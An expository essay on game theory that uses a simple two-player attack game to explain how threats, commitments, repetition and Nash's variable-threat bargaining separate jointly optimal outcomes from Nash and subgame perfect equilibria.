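# Threats, Counter-Threats and the Gap Between Jointly Optimal Outcomes and Nash Equilibria

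## Joint optimality, equilibrium and the power to destroy

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Its first great success was the analysis of pure conflict, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Most real quarrels are not like this. Two neighbours, two firms or two governments usually do well if they leave each other alone, but each can hurt the other. Either side may then threaten harm to try to get money or concessions.

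In any such situation, one can ask which outcome is best for the two sides jointly, which outcome is stable when each side looks after itself, and who ends up paying whom. Sometimes a single outcome answers all three questions. Threats can make the answers differ, and how much they differ depends mostly on whether the two sides can bind themselves to agreements, threats, both, or neither. A game with four cells is enough to show how.

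### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

The standard definitions come from the mathematician John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which defines a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite list of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy is a complete plan of action. The payoff function assigns the player a number for every combination of strategies the players might choose.

These numbers are utilities. They measure how strongly a player prefers one result to another, taking into account everything the player cares about, including spite and generosity. The value of a gamble is its expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 6 or 2 is worth 4. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists the assumptions that make such a scale possible, including that a person can rank any two prospects and that someone who prefers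 A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so two people who each receive a payoff of 6 are not, by that fact alone, equally well off.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's strategies, and the player evaluates the mixture by its expected utility.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, the strategies s form an equilibrium if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative tᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though it may involve mixed strategies. The definition does not require an equilibrium to be good for any player.

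### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack the other. Each gets a payoff of 6 if neither attacks. Attacking lowers the attacker's own payoff by 1. Ann's attack lowers Ben's payoff by 5, and Ben's attack lowers Ann's by 3. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben stays peaceful | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays peaceful** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **Ann attacks** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |

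An attack in this game is pure destruction. The attacker carries nothing off, and pays for the privilege.

Ann's best choice doesn't depend on Ben's. If Ben stays peaceful, she gets 6 by staying peaceful and 5 by attacking. If Ben attacks, she gets 3 by staying peaceful and 2 by attacking. Ben also does better by staying peaceful, getting 6 rather than 5 if Ann is peaceful and 1 rather than 0 if she attacks. A strategy strictly dominates another when it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the others do, and Nash noted that no equilibrium can contain a strictly dominated strategy. So when Ann and Ben play the game once, the only equilibrium is mutual peace at (6, 6).

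Randomising changes nothing. Suppose Ann attacks with probability p and Ben with probability q. Then:

- Ann's expected payoff is 6 − p − 3q.
- Ben's expected payoff is 6 − q − 5p.

Each player does best by setting their own probability to zero, but each player's payoff depends more on the other's choice than on their own. Ann can change her own payoff by at most 1, while Ben can change it by 3. Ben can change his own payoff by at most 1, while Ann can change it by 5.

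The standard measure of that vulnerability is a player's security level, or minmax payoff, which is the most they can get when the other player does everything possible to hold them down. The worst Ben can do to Ann is to attack for certain. Her payoff is then 3 − p, so her best reply is to stay peaceful, which gives her a security level of 3. If Ann does her worst to Ben, his payoff is 1 − q, so he also stays peaceful and his security level is 1. In a two-player game with mixed strategies, the security level is also what a player can guarantee without knowing the other's choice in advance.

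Both numbers are floors, not forecasts. They show that Ben has more to lose, since he can fall by 5 from the peaceful outcome and Ann by only 3. The outcome (2, 0) is below both floors, and Ann and Ben can reach it only if each spends an extra unit on hurting the other.

### The frontier, with and without payments

Economists judge joint outcomes by a criterion that goes back to the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. The Pareto frontier, also called the "multi-agent-optimal boundary", is the set of outcomes where no Pareto improvement is possible, so no player can gain unless another loses.

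In the table above, the frontier is the single point (6, 6). Neither player gets more than 6 in any cell, and a lottery over cells averages their payoffs, so it can't give either player more than 6 either. Peace is the best outcome for both Ann and Ben, so they have nothing to bargain over.

Side payments, which are transfers of money or utility from one player to another, change this. Suppose that Ann and Ben measure their payoffs in a common currency and can transfer them without loss. They are then limited only by their total payoff, which is 12 under peace, 8 if Ben alone attacks, 6 if Ann alone attacks, and 2 if both attack. If the total is below 12, they could both gain by making peace and sharing the difference. Once it is 12, neither can gain unless the other loses. The frontier therefore becomes the line of all divisions in which the payoffs sum to 12, such as (6, 6), (9, 3) and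 (4, 8).

An example in Nash's 1950 paper shows how the frontier of jointly optimal outcomes depends on the means of payment. Two boys, Bill and Jack, barter their belongings without money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers their joint gain by 1. It serves as an inefficient substitute for money. If the boys' utilities were sums of money and they had cash, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack 5 instead. The joint gain would rise from 17 to 18, and under Nash's solution each boy would gain 9. The original barter is on the frontier only because the boys have no money.

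Frictionless payment is a strong assumption. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume transferable or even comparable utilities in the theory of cooperation, and preferred to model any possible transfers as moves in the game. The assumption is still useful for Ann and Ben because it reduces questions of division to simple arithmetic.

### When the stable outcome is not the best one

For Ann and Ben, self-interest and joint interest coincide. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most famous game in the field because in it they conflict. Whatever the other does, each of two suspects does better by confessing, yet both would prefer that neither confess. The mathematician Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, invented the game in the spring of 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Tucker wanted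 an example of an equilibrium that is bad for the people in it.

Nash gave an example of this type of game in 1951. If both players choose their first strategy, each gets 1. A player who switches alone gets 10 and leaves the other with −10. If both switch, each gets −1. Switching strictly dominates, so the only equilibrium is (−1, −1), although both players would do better at (1, 1).

The two games differ in whether a harmful move benefits the player who makes it. In Nash's example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, switching raises a player's payoff by 9 and lowers the other's by 11, whatever the other does. Selfish players therefore switch and end up inside the frontier. An attack by Ann lowers her own payoff by 1 and Ben's by 5. Switching and attacking both reduce the total payoff. But Ann and Ben have no reason to attack for its own sake, so they reach the frontier without contracts, trust or good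 will.

Joint optimality and stability are therefore separate properties, and one has to check both. The analysis can't stop at (6, 6), where Ann and Ben avoid pointless fighting, because an attack that nobody wants to carry out can still be worth threatening.

### Who gets what

From here on, a threat is a declared intention to harm the other player, at some loss to oneself, unless they comply. For example, Ann might tell Ben that she will attack unless he pays her 3. A counter-threat is a declared intention to respond with harm to a threat or its execution. Ben might reply that he will attack if she does, which would reduce Ann's payoff from attacking from 5 to 2 and make Ben lose his last unit.

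Suppose that Ben believes Ann and makes no counter-threat. He pays, because paying leaves him with 3 and refusing leaves him with 1. The result is (9, 3). No attack takes place, the payoffs sum to 12, and the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, as is (6, 6). Returning to (6, 6) would not be a Pareto improvement, because Ann would lose 3. Readers who take "optimal" to mean "fair", or even "free of coercion", will misread much of this literature.

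In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) separated the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining, the search for adjustments that benefit both sides, from its "distributional" aspect, where more for one means less for the other. An insurer improves efficiency if it saves money by paying a client cash instead of repairing the car, and the client prefers the cash. Two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one have a distributional problem, because one of them has to back up. In Ann and Ben's case, efficiency concerns whether the total reaches 12, and distribution concerns where on the line they end up.

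Efficiency and stability may not determine how payoffs are divided. Another of Nash's small examples has two equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both are efficient when the players cannot pay each other, but each player prefers a different one.

The power to destroy creates a dispute of this sort. If neither player could attack, neither would have any reason to accept less than 6, so (6, 6) would be the only division of the 12 that both would accept. Once attacks are possible, a player facing a believable threat will accept anything above their security level. Ann could demand almost 5, which would bring the result close to (11, 1). Ben, if he made the threat, could demand almost 3 and bring it close to (3, 9). The ability to attack adds nothing to the total, but it gives the players a stretch of the line 8 units long to fight over.

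Threats can also reintroduce waste. Suppose that Ann cannot withdraw her demand for 3, and that Ben, out of pride or disbelief, refuses with probability one half. Ann then expects 7, the average of 9 and 5, which is more than the 6 she would get without the threat. Ben expects 2. Their expected joint total falls from 12 to 9, but Ann would still make the threat because it raises her own expected payoff.

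### The power to bind oneself

So far we have assumed that Ann would really attack. But once Ben has refused to pay, Ann gets 5 if she attacks and 6 if she drops the matter. If Ben realizes this, he will refuse to pay. Ann's threat can work only if she can make a binding commitment, meaning a choice of future action that she can no longer revoke, or if something outside this single encounter, such as the prospect of meeting again, gives her a reason to follow through.

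Schelling showed how a commitment of this kind can work even between people who know everything about each other. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away, and the seller can see that he would. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets his price because he has made his own options worse. The commitment can fail, as Schelling also noted, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

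The house buyer can do no worse to the seller than refuse to trade. Nash's 1950 bargaining theory covers only situations like this, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. It therefore leaves out Ann and Ben, each of whom can ruin the other's day by acting alone. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role.

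The extension needs a way to enforce agreements and make threats binding. At the 1994 seminar, John Harsanyi, who shared the Nobel prize with Nash, defined a game as cooperative if the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and non-cooperative if they can make neither. Nash had imagined an umpire who enforces the players' agreements. Ann and Ben have no umpire yet. With the payoffs in the table, only one round to play and no way for Ann to bind herself, Ben does best to keep his money whatever Ann demands.

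## Threats when nothing is binding

Suppose that Ann and Ben meet once and act in turn. Ann demands 5. Ben pays or refuses, and Ann then attacks him or leaves him alone. Nothing binds either of them. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are:

| | Ann leaves Ben alone | Ann attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben pays 5** | 11, 1 | 10, −4 |
| **Ben refuses** | 6, 6 | 5, 1 |

Ann's strategy has to cover both of Ben's possible answers. Suppose she plans to attack if he refuses and to leave him alone if he pays. Ben then gets 1 whether he pays or refuses, so paying is a best reply. If she asked for 4.99, paying would be his only best reply. Ann gets 11 and can't improve on it. Her plan to attack doesn't lower her payoff, because Ben never refuses. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (11, 1).

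But Ann would not carry out the attack on which this equilibrium depends. A Nash equilibrium only requires each strategy to be a best response to the other players' strategies, so a player can plan something absurd for a situation that never comes up. A stricter definition, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point on, when everyone knows what has happened so far.

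If Ben refuses, only Ann has a choice left, and she does better by leaving him alone. Ben therefore refuses, and the result is (6, 6). Solving a game from the last decision back to the first is called backward induction.

Ben's counter-threat to retaliate if Ann attacks is also not credible. Once Ann has attacked, Ben gets 1 by doing nothing and 0 by retaliating, so he does nothing. The only subgame perfect outcome is still (6, 6).

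This conclusion depends on the payoffs being complete. If Ann would enjoy revenge enough to outweigh the loss of 1, the table misstates her payoffs, and her threat is credible. People do give up money to punish others, as in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers as little as possible. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation notes that people typically reject unfair splits, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat in a single encounter.

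### Ways of making a threat believable

Ann's threat fails because attacking lowers her payoff by 1. If backing down lowered it by more than 1, she would attack, and Ben would have to take her seriously. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) catalogued ways to bring this about. In Schelling's account, a threatener does not want to carry out the threat, either before or after the other side chooses, but has a reason to become bound to it, because making the punishment more certain makes it less likely to be needed.

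A threatener can stake a reputation on a threat, so that backing down would weaken every later one. This requires later encounters and an audience, which may be the threatened person. A threatener can also hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. Or the threatener can leave the other side with the last chance to avoid disaster. A man who visibly carries explosives that he can't control may deter an assault better than one who can choose whether to set them off.

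A side can gain by removing its own options, even when doing so looks reckless. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a crisis in which two sides each escalate or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one escalates alone, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5. In the mixed equilibrium, each side escalates with probability 1/5 and expects −0.2. If one side visibly destroys its means of holding back, its opponent must choose between −1 and −5 and gives way, so the first side gets 1. This works only if the opponent knows about the destruction. Slantchev's cautionary example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine without telling the Americans.

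Schelling also recommended exact terms. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to find that the forbidden act didn't quite take place, and vague terms make that possible. He also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid may be hard to believe because carrying it out would be so painful, but the donor can cut a little aid for each small misuse of funds, and the first few cuts make the later ones believable. The threatened side can also act in small steps, as in the "salami tactics" Slantchev describes, where an aggressor makes advances too small to trigger the promised response.

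A potential target can also complete the forbidden act before anyone threatens them, or make themselves impossible to reach. Schelling suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, a law immediately confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to bargain with. Being stubborn or out of town can discourage someone from making a threat, but it does no good once the threatener is bound. Ben might also adopt a general policy of never paying, though that raises other problems.

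A threat also needs a matching promise, because Ben has no reason to pay if Ann will attack anyway. In this single encounter her promise is easy to believe, since attacking after he pays would lower her payoff from 11 to 10. But a kidnapper's victim may find no convincing way to promise not to go to the police.

### Leaving something to chance

A threat can be too large for its purpose. If it works, its size doesn't matter, because nobody carries it out. But threats sometimes fail, and carrying out a larger one does more damage. Schelling proposed threatening a probability of harm rather than certain harm.

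Suppose Ann demands 3 and can bind herself to a lottery in which she attacks with probability π if Ben refuses. Ben expects 6 − 5π from refusing and gets 3 from paying, so he prefers to pay once π is above 0.6. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example, there is an even chance that he will refuse regardless. Threatening to attack with certainty gave Ann 7 and Ben 2. With π just above 0.6, she expects about 7.2 and he expects about 3, so the joint total rises from 9 to about 10.2. Schelling also found in his own examples that the best threat is the smallest one that still works.

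Such a lottery still needs something to bind Ann to it. Schelling's more famous idea, "the threat that leaves something to chance", relies on risks that nobody fully controls. Ordinarily, a threatener who says "I may attack" admits that they can still choose not to, which encourages the other side to guess that they won't. The admission weakens the threat less if the threatener doesn't fully control the outcome. The United States might not choose all-out war over a minor Soviet advance, but a crisis could cause one through a false alarm, a misreading or a panicked officer. Schelling interpreted limited war in this way. Besides doing direct damage, it exposes both sides to a risk of something much worse, which either side can use to press the other.

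In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver couldn't credibly threaten to kill them both, but he can bear a moderate risk of a crash for a short time, and the hitchhiker can end the risk by complying.

Ann could try something similar. Suppose she can take a step that carries a 10% chance of an attack she can't stop. The step lowers her expected payoff by 0.1 and Ben's by 0.5. It would be worth taking if it made him pay 3, and if he refused, she could take another. But if both know how many steps she has, they know that after the last one she has no further step to threaten him with. Once Ben has refused for the last time, taking that step would only lower her expected payoff by 0.1, so she won't take it. That makes the step before it equally pointless, and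 so on back to the first.

### The chain-store paradox

The same reasoning casts doubt on reputation, the most natural source of credibility. In *The chain store paradox*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1978) imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters and the chain tolerates it, each gets 2. If it enters and the chain starts a price war, both get 0.

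In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it tolerates entry. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the 19th town can't deter the 20th competitor, and the chain tolerates entry there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. Fighting the first few entrants seems like common sense because the chain would earn 81 if it fought two, scared off the next 15 and tolerated the last three. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that "always fight, never enter" is also a Nash equilibrium. Like Ann's (11, 1), it depends on the threat of fights that the chain would not start.

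If Ann meets Ben, or a series of players in Ben's position, a known number of times, she is in the chain's position. She won't attack in the last meeting, so an attack in the one before it gains her nothing. Backward induction therefore gives (6, 6) in every meeting, which is good for Ben if he can rely on it.

Selten doubted that anyone would behave this way. In a 1974 version of the paper, he called the disagreement between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning "disturbing", and thought that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, kept the backward reasoning but argued that players should assign their own probabilities to every later choice instead of treating those choices as certain. On this view, Ben should pay 3 whenever he thinks there is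 more than a 60% chance of an attack if he refuses, whatever a perfectly rational Ann would do.

David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed a related answer in the early 1980s. If there is even a small chance that Ann is someone who always attacks when refused, a calculating Ann has a reason to act like that person while many meetings remain. This restores reputation, but the prediction then depends on which kind of "craziness" the theorist assumes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a long two-player game, a suitable small chance of craziness can support almost any average payoffs above the players' security levels.

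### When there is no last round

Backward induction needs a last round to start from, so it can't be used if Ann and Ben expect to keep meeting with no known end. The outcome then depends on how much they care about the future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this: a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does a chance that the relationship will end. To compare streams of payoffs with the numbers in the table, game theorists use the discounted average, (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …), where u₁ is the payoff in the first round, u₂ in the second, and so on.

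The central result is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, the endlessly repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that they can produce by mixing the cells of the one-round game and that gives each player more than their security level. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that produces those payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the security level for ever. A sufficiently patient player would lose more from this punishment than they would gain by departing.

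For Ann and Ben, this means that any mixture of the four cells that gives Ann more than 3 and Ben more than 1 can be an equilibrium. Mutual peace is still one, but it now has infinitely many rivals, and every one of them is worse for both players. (Analogous theorems exist for one-shot games in which players can make conditional commitments.)

These are Nash equilibria, so players may have no reason to carry out the punishments they threaten. If players don't discount the future, they can solve this by threatening to punish anyone who refuses to punish, then anyone who refuses to punish that person, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin showed why this can fail with discounting. In their example, punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, so each further layer of punishment has to last longer than the one before. But players who discount the future care little about distant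 rounds, so beyond some point, lengthening a punishment hardly makes it worse.

Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is simpler. After any departure from the original pattern, both players hold down each other's payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to it. If either skips a round of punishment, the count starts again. Ann and Ben would both attack, giving Ann 2 and Ben 0 per round, both below their security levels. Each could gain 1 by skipping an attack, but would then wait longer for the original pattern to resume. Using this strategy, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the folk theorem holds for subgame perfect equilibria in every two-player game.

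Three or more players may be unable to hold each other to their security levels simultaneously. The theorem then needs an extra condition, "full dimensionality", which in effect means that the players' payoffs can vary independently. This lets the group give the punishers a small reward afterwards without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin gave a three-player game in which everyone always gets the same payoff, so no such reward is possible. Each player's security level in that game is 0, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

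### Taking turns to attack

These equilibria can be bad for both players. For example, suppose Ann attacks in odd rounds and Ben in even rounds. The payoffs alternate between (5, 1) and (3, 5), averaging about (4, 3) for patient players. Both would be better off at (6, 6), and neither gains anything from the attacks. They keep attacking because each expects to be attacked in every later round if they skip a turn.

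Consider Ann when it is her turn. If she attacks and the pattern continues, she averages (5 + 3δ)/(1 + δ). If she stays peaceful, she gets 6 now and 3 for ever after, an average of 6 − 3δ. Attacking is at least as good when

5 + 3δ ≥ (6 − 3δ)(1 + δ),

which simplifies to 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/√3, about 0.58. Ben has further to fall, since his security level is 1, and the same calculation for him gives 5δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.45. Ann's condition is the stricter one, so taking turns is a Nash equilibrium once δ reaches 0.58. That is not an extreme degree of patience. A pair who didn't discount at all, but had a 40% chance of parting after each round, would have a δ of 0.6.

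Subgame perfection also requires that Ben have a reason to carry out his threat. If Ann skips her turn, he is supposed to attack her forever, which gives him 5 a round when he could have 6 by relenting. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, supplied a simple reason not to relent for games in which every player would rather punish than be punished. A punisher who stops trades places with the victim.

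Ben would then compare getting 5 every round with getting 6 once and 1 in every later round, so he keeps attacking if δ is at least 1/5. In the opposite case, where Ann is punishing Ben, she compares 5 every round with 6 once and 3 in every later round, so she keeps attacking if δ is at least 1/3. Both conditions already hold at δ = 0.58. Subgame perfection therefore does not rule out endless alternating attacks, although it ruled out Ann's threat in a single encounter.

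Repetition also makes extortion possible again. Suppose Ben can pay Ann at the start of each round, and she attacks him in every round starting with the first one in which he refuses. The same switch of roles keeps her attacking if δ is at least 1/3. Ben gets 3 a round if he pays her 3, but only 1 a round if he refuses, so he pays. The payoffs are then (9, 3) in every round, and this is a subgame perfect equilibrium that needs no contract or binding commitment. In another equilibrium Ben extorts money from Ann, and in a third they leave each other alone. The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible but gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the others.

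### Equilibria that nobody wants

Jessica Taylor's *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) gives an extreme example. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone wants the temperature as low as possible, so in a single round everyone would choose 30. In Taylor's repeated game, they all choose 99. If anyone sets a dial below the prescribed number, everyone is supposed to choose 100 in the next round. They return to 99 once everyone complies for a round.

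A prisoner who turns the dial from 99 to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees now but heats it by a full degree in the next round. During a punishment round, a prisoner who refuses to join in cools the room by 0.7 degrees but prolongs the punishment by a round, which makes that round one degree hotter. With a discount factor of at least 0.7, neither move benefits the prisoner. Taylor's rule is therefore subgame perfect, even though the prisoners have identical interests and full dimensionality fails. Full dimensionality is sufficient for the folk theorem, but a particular bad equilibrium can exist without it.

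Whether an equilibrium sustained by threats is subgame perfect depends on the details of the punishment. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a follow-up meant to clarify the example, has everyone set their dial to 100 for ever after anyone deviates once. This is a Nash equilibrium for patient prisoners, but it isn't subgame perfect. Once the punishment has begun, nothing worse can follow, so each prisoner would do better to turn their own dial down.

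Many readers objected that real prisoners would never get stuck like this. If two of them chose 30 and everyone else retaliated with 100, the temperature would be 98.6, which is better for all than 99. The equilibrium therefore withstands any one person's departure but isn't a strong Nash equilibrium, which no group of players can profitably leave together. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* makes a related criticism of the 99-degree version. At 80 degrees, it would take 29 rebels to beat the equilibrium against full retaliation, so the milder equilibrium is harder to escape. One reader simulated learning agents that started with randomly chosen strategies, and in all ten runs they settled on 30. This is some evidence that such agents wouldn't fall into the bad equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether they would leave it if they all began there.

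Taylor's dialogue also contains a broader argument, that adding a costly way to punish makes more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones. This is true for Ann and Ben, who would have (6, 6) without attacks, because attacks add only worse outcomes. The general claim is too strong, because harsher punishments can help impatient players cooperate. In Nash's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches alone gets 10 instead of 1. If the only punishment is for both players to switch for ever, which gives each of them −1 a round, cooperation needs a δ of at least 9/11, about 0.82. If the players could credibly hold an offender to −10 a round instead, a δ of 0.45 would be enough.

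Bad equilibria can arise without threats. Stuart Armstrong's *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* (2019) describes a game in which two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one gives the other 2p. If both name the same positive amount, either can gain a penny by naming a penny less. The undercutting stops only at zero, the sole equilibrium, although the players could have received £1,000,000 each. Armstrong also gives a two-option version, a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the equilibrium is barely better than the worst possible outcome.

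The causes differ, so the remedies would too. Armstrong's players lose a fortune because each can gain a little by undercutting, and a repeated relationship could help them by making undercutting lead to losses later. Taylor's prisoners and the alternating attackers gain nothing from doing harm in any single round, and their expectations can trap them only because the rounds repeat.

### Agreeing to stop

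Two people who are taking turns attacking each other might just agree to stop. Game theorists took up this objection in the late 1980s under the name "renegotiation-proofness". Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) gives the best-known definitions, and Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed a similar idea the same year.

An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where they would all prefer to move to another part of the same equilibrium. Permanent punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test. After a betrayal, both players face −1 forever, though they could agree to resume cooperating and get 1 each. If they expect to forgive, the punishment deters nobody. Making the punishment benefit the victim fixes this. The offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, so the offender gets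 −10 and the victim gets 10, and then both cooperate again. The victim gains from that round and so has no reason to skip it. In Nash's example, this punishment works when δ is at least 9/11, the same threshold as before.

Perhaps surprisingly, the alternating attacks pass the test. With the switching roles described above, all the payoffs that the equilibrium can lead to, at any point, lie on the line between (3, 5) and (5, 1). Moving along that line helps one player only by hurting the other, so Ann and Ben never both want to jump from one part of the equilibrium to another. They would both prefer permanent peace, but that is a different equilibrium.

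Farrell and Maskin's strong version accounts for this by also rejecting an equilibrium if, at some point, the players would all prefer another equilibrium that is itself weakly renegotiation-proof. Permanent peace is weakly renegotiation-proof. If Ann and Ben can't pay each other, it also beats every other combination of payoffs they can reach, so only (6, 6) survives.

This is a good reason to doubt that two people who can talk would attack each other for ever. It is less clear how far the argument extends. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The approach also assumes that players can meet, agree and switch together, and that they will trust a player who has just broken one understanding to keep the next. A hundred prisoners who can't speak to one another, or two governments in a crisis, may not meet these conditions.

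Renegotiation also undermines extortion much less than it undermines mutual harm. Ann would never agree to exchange (9, 3) for (6, 6). Renegotiation can still undermine her punishment, because if Ben refuses and Ann attacks for ever, they get (5, 1) a round, and both would rather go back to (9, 3). But Ann can use a punishment that compensates her for carrying it out. Let the discount factor δ be 0.8, and suppose that after a refusal she attacks once, getting 5 in that round instead of 9. In the next round Ben owes her the usual 3 plus 5 in compensation. After discounting, the extra 5 is worth exactly the 4 she lost. If she lets a refusal pass, he owes nothing extra.

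Each of them then has a reason to comply:

- Ben averages 3 by paying on time and 1.8 if he refuses once and then pays what he owes.
- Once he owes compensation, he averages 2 by paying it and 1.8 by putting it off for another round.
- After a refusal, Ann averages 9 by attacking and 8.4 by letting it pass.

At the start of every round, Ann and Ben's combined payoff from that point on averages 12, so they have nothing to gain jointly by renegotiating. They would gain if they could talk between the refusal and the attack, since both would rather skip the attack and settle the debt later. The scheme therefore depends on there being too little time to talk at that point. It works equally well with the roles reversed, with Ben collecting 2 a round from Ann and 3.75 in compensation after a refusal. Renegotiation-proofness gives no reason to expect one arrangement over the other.

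## When agreements and threats are both binding

Suppose an umpire enforces whatever Ann and Ben commit to. If they sign an agreement, both must keep it. If Ann threatens to attack unless they agree, she must attack if the talks fail, even though attacking lowers her payoff by 1. Under these rules, the theory predicts peace and a payment of 1 from Ben to Ann, so the payoffs are (7, 5).

The prediction comes from Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining with variable threats, which builds on his 1950 theory of bargaining with fixed threats.

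### Dividing a gain

The payoffs that the players get if negotiation fails are the disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂). The Nash bargaining solution is the available outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over that point,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among outcomes that leave neither player below it.

Bill and Jack's barter shows how the product of their gains determines the outcome. If Bill keeps his ball, he gains 14 and Jack gains 4, for a product of 56. If he hands it over, he gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, so he hands it over. The product depends on proportional changes, so the 25% rise in Jack's gain outweighs the fall of about 14% in Bill's.

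Four axioms lead to this formula:

- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility doesn't change the outcome that the players choose.
- **Efficiency.** The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry.** If the bargaining situation looks the same from both sides, the players gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the players would choose some outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

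Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies all four axioms. We can choose the players' scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Every available outcome then lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because a lottery that mixed a little of any outcome above the line with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. A large enough symmetric square with one side on that line therefore contains all the outcomes. By symmetry and efficiency, the players would choose (1, 1) from this square. The actual set of outcomes is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom they choose (1, 1) there too.

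Side payments make the rule much simpler. If the largest total is s, the players divide s, and two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each player gets their disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds:

u₁ = d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

u₂ = d₂ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2

The disagreement payoffs affect the division only through their difference. Disagreement points of (5, 3) and (2, 0) lead to the same division, although the second would be much worse for both players. So Ann gains if she can lower Ben's disagreement payoff by more than she lowers her own.

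### Choosing the threats

Nash's 1953 game has two stages. In the first, each player independently commits to a threat, which may be a mixed strategy. The payoffs from carrying out both threats are the threat point. In the second, the players bargain, with the threat point as their disagreement point. If they agree, they carry out the agreement and the threats lapse. If they don't, an umpire makes both carry out their threats.

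Ann and Ben can each threaten to attack, or can commit to staying peaceful if the talks fail. The equal-gains rule turns each pair of commitments into a final division of the 12:

| | Ben commits to peace | Ben threatens to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann commits to peace** | 6, 6 | 5, 7 |
| **Ann threatens to attack** | 8, 4 | 7, 5 |

Ann and Ben each do better by threatening to attack, whatever the other does. The threat point is therefore (2, 0), their payoffs if both attack. Agreement would add 10 to their total, so each gains 5, and the result is (7, 5).

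The payoffs in each entry of this table add up to 12. The original game had totals as low as 2, and Ann and Ben shared an interest in avoiding them. That shared interest disappears when they choose their threats, because they expect to end up on the frontier whatever they threaten, and there one player's gain is the other's loss. Choosing threats is therefore a game of pure conflict, even when the underlying game is mostly about cooperation.

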